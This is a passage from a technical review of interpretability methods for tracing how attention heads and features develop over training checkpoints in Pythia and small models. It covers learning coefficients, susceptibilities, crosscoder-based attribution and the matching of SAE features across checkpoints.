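It is less certain whether the estimates are still informative in an ordinary language model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested them in Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints. They used interventions to identify 26 heads and MLPs that help the model close nested brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 heads and MLPs and compared it with the damage from ablating each one.

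The standard sampling method failed an early check. It moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the copies were no longer usefully close to the trained model. When the movement was restricted enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate contained no information from the data. Ji and colleagues instead calculated how steeply the predictions change in every direction a component's weights can move.

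From one checkpoint to the next, a component's average steepness rose and fell with its ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. Pairing each component's steepness with the whole model's median ablation curve instead gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects changes shared across the whole model.

The number of constrained directions, which is closer to what the learning coefficient measures, was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the model-wide curve. But for the 26 components in the bracket circuit, the correlation with ablation effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained, so the count hardly changed. The count may therefore reflect the appearance of a new function but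 not most of its later growth.

The eight heads in the first layer show why groups of heads need to be measured as groups. Ablating all eight together did far more damage than the sum of the single ablations. The sum of their steepness values correlated with the sum of the single ablation effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). Their joint learning coefficient was 5.8 per cent lower than the sum of their separate coefficients, which is expected if the heads partly duplicate each other.

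These results all concern one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficients ranked the components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Heads that respond to the same data

A learning coefficient gives one number for each head. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that also depends on the prediction being made. The susceptibility of a head describes how it responds to a small shift in the data, for instance towards texts with more repetition. Researchers can estimate it without changing the data, by making many small changes to the head's weights and measuring, for each change, how much the average loss rises and how much more the loss on one particular prediction rises than the average. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities.

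| Altered copy of the head | Rise in average loss | Excess for prediction X | Excess for prediction Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Susceptibility | | −1.33 | +0.67 |

In this invented case, damage to the head harms X more than it harms most predictions, so X has a negative susceptibility. The damage harms Y less than average, so Y has a positive susceptibility.

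Repeating this for many predictions and every head gives a table of responses, with a row for each prediction and a column for each head. Suppose head A has values of −3 on induction examples and 0 on brackets, head B has −1.5 and 0, and head C has 0 and −2. A singular value decomposition of the table finds one pattern in which A and B respond to induction in a ratio of 2 to 1, and a second in which only C responds, to brackets. Head B belongs to the induction group even though it responds half as strongly as A, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold or specify where a head should attend.

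*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this decomposition linked induction examples to the induction circuit in an attention-only model with 3 million parameters, and that later work followed the circuit's development through training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the heads of the same model and repeats the analysis on three more models with different starting weights. Earlier research had identified two previous-token heads and two induction heads in the first model. These known heads make a good test of the method, but results from such a small model don't show how well it finds groups that nobody has described.

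Measuring parts of a model separately can reveal changes that don't appear in a measurement of the whole model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) examines a network that learns from the motion of colliding particles. Early in training, the attention heads' susceptibility to data with many collisions was positive. It quickly turned negative at about the time the network learned to handle collisions, while the whole network's susceptibility stayed flat.

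Heads that respond to the same data may still have different functions. The two heads of an induction circuit should both respond to repeated text because each needs the other, but two duplicate induction heads should both respond to it too. Blocking the path from one head to the other can distinguish these cases, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with brackets. A susceptibility also doesn't show whether a change came from the QK circuit or the OV circuit, although one could in principle separate them by altering only a head's query and key weights.

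### Running a decomposition at every checkpoint

To trace how attention patterns form, researchers would ideally apply QK attribution, Lorsa or VPD to a whole series of checkpoints. QK attribution is probably the easiest to extend, because a crosscoder can supply its features. Using the crosscoder's directions at checkpoint t, the interaction between a query feature a and a key feature c becomes

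G_ac,t = f_a,t W_QK,t f_c,tᵀ / √d_head

The labels a and c stay the same while the directions and the head's matrix change. Ge and colleagues have trained crosscoders on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, so most of the preparation is done for one small model.

A rise in G can come from changes in the head's matrix or in the directions of the features it reads. Suppose G rises from 0.1 to 0.8 between two checkpoints, and that it is 0.2 with the new matrix and old directions and 0.5 with the old matrix and new directions. Changing the matrix adds 0.1 if it is done first and 0.3 if it is done second, for an average of 0.2. Changing the directions adds 0.4 if it is done first and 0.6 if it is done second, for an average of 0.5. Most of the rise would then be due to the new directions, which come from earlier layers, even though the head's attention changed.

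Ji and colleagues used this averaging over mixed checkpoints to explain changes in steepness. They attributed only 21 per cent of the change to a component's own weights, 35 per cent to earlier parts of the model and 44 per cent to later ones. The method needs checkpoints that are close together, because if the whole residual stream has rotated between them, as it may around step 1,000, the old directions no longer match the new matrix and both mixtures give a value near zero.

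Lorsa and VPD would take much more computation. Replacing all 12 attention layers of Pythia-160M at Ge and colleagues' 32 checkpoints would require 384 Lorsa layers. VPD would have to estimate the importance of its subcomponents again at each checkpoint, and Bushnaq and colleagues used a second network larger than the model itself to make that estimate. For comparison, Bayazit and colleagues report that a crosscoder for one layer and three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

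### Matching units when one splits

Separate fits also produce separate lists of units, so a researcher has to decide which ones correspond. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of seven checkpoints and four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They paired features between neighbouring checkpoints by how closely their activations correlated on the same 20,000 tokens. Each feature could have at most one partner, and the correlation had to be at least 0.5. They counted a later feature without a partner as born and an earlier one as dead.

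For example, an early unit might be active on 20 of 1,000 tokens, all 20 of them repeated names. At the next checkpoint, the fit might divide those 20 tokens among several units of equal strength.

| Later units | Tokens for each | Correlation with the early unit | What the matching records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 12 and 8 | 0.77 and 0.63 | The early unit survives and one unit is born |
| Four | 5 each | 0.496 | The early unit dies and four are born |

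When a unit splits, the model may have learned to distinguish first names from surnames, or only the fit may have changed. In both cases, the later units together are active on exactly the same tokens as the original unit. One-to-one matching can't represent a split, and when there are four parts, it treats the original unit as lost and all four parts as new.

A better record would also include containment, the share of the tokens activating a later unit that had also activated the early unit. Here it is 100 per cent for every later unit, which identifies the split. Stecher and colleagues use a similar measure to relate broad features to narrow ones.

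Fitting the early checkpoint again from a different random start helps test whether the model itself has changed. If the second fit also divides the names in two, the split is not evidence that training changed the model. The same comparison gives a baseline for whole lists of units. If 30 per cent of units have no partner in two fits of one checkpoint, and 35 per cent have none in fits of neighbouring checkpoints, training accounts for only a small part of the turnover.

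Starting each fit from the previous one makes the units easier to follow, but a unit may then persist because the fit inherited it. A crosscoder avoids separate lists, though Ge and colleagues found that it occasionally split one very active feature into several similar ones.

Matching features by their activations works even when their directions rotate. In each model, Stecher and colleagues found about 50 long-lived features whose activations at step 1,000 already resembled their final ones, although their directions were still almost unrelated to the final directions. They conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction. However, their selection favours this result, because they counted a feature as long-lived only if its activations stayed similar from one checkpoint to the next.

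Matching attention units between checkpoints requires more than comparing their activations. All the Lorsa units in a group share one attention pattern, and a unit's activation can stay the same while it comes to read from a different position, so a match should also compare where the information came from. The VPD query subcomponent behind most previous-token attention in Bushnaq and colleagues' model was necessary on almost every token, so the tokens where it is necessary would barely distinguish it from any other subcomponent that is necessary almost everywhere. Telling them apart would require comparing what they do, for example how their effect on the attention score changes with distance.

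### Testing a proposed history

Even a reliable match shows only that one unit appeared before another. To find out whether the later unit depended on the earlier one, researchers have to intervene during training, as Singh and colleagues did by clamping parts of the induction circuit.

One could use VPD to test whether a pair of query and key subcomponents helps a later attention pattern form. The researcher would subtract the pair from one copy of an early checkpoint. A second copy would instead lose an unrelated pair whose removal raises the loss by a similar amount. Both copies would then continue training on the same data. If the pattern appeared on time in the second copy but late or not at all in the first, the first pair probably helped it form. Gradient descent could relearn that pair after a single subtraction, so the researcher would have to keep blocking it throughout the run.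 The model might also form the same pattern in other heads, so the test should measure the feature's total across all heads.
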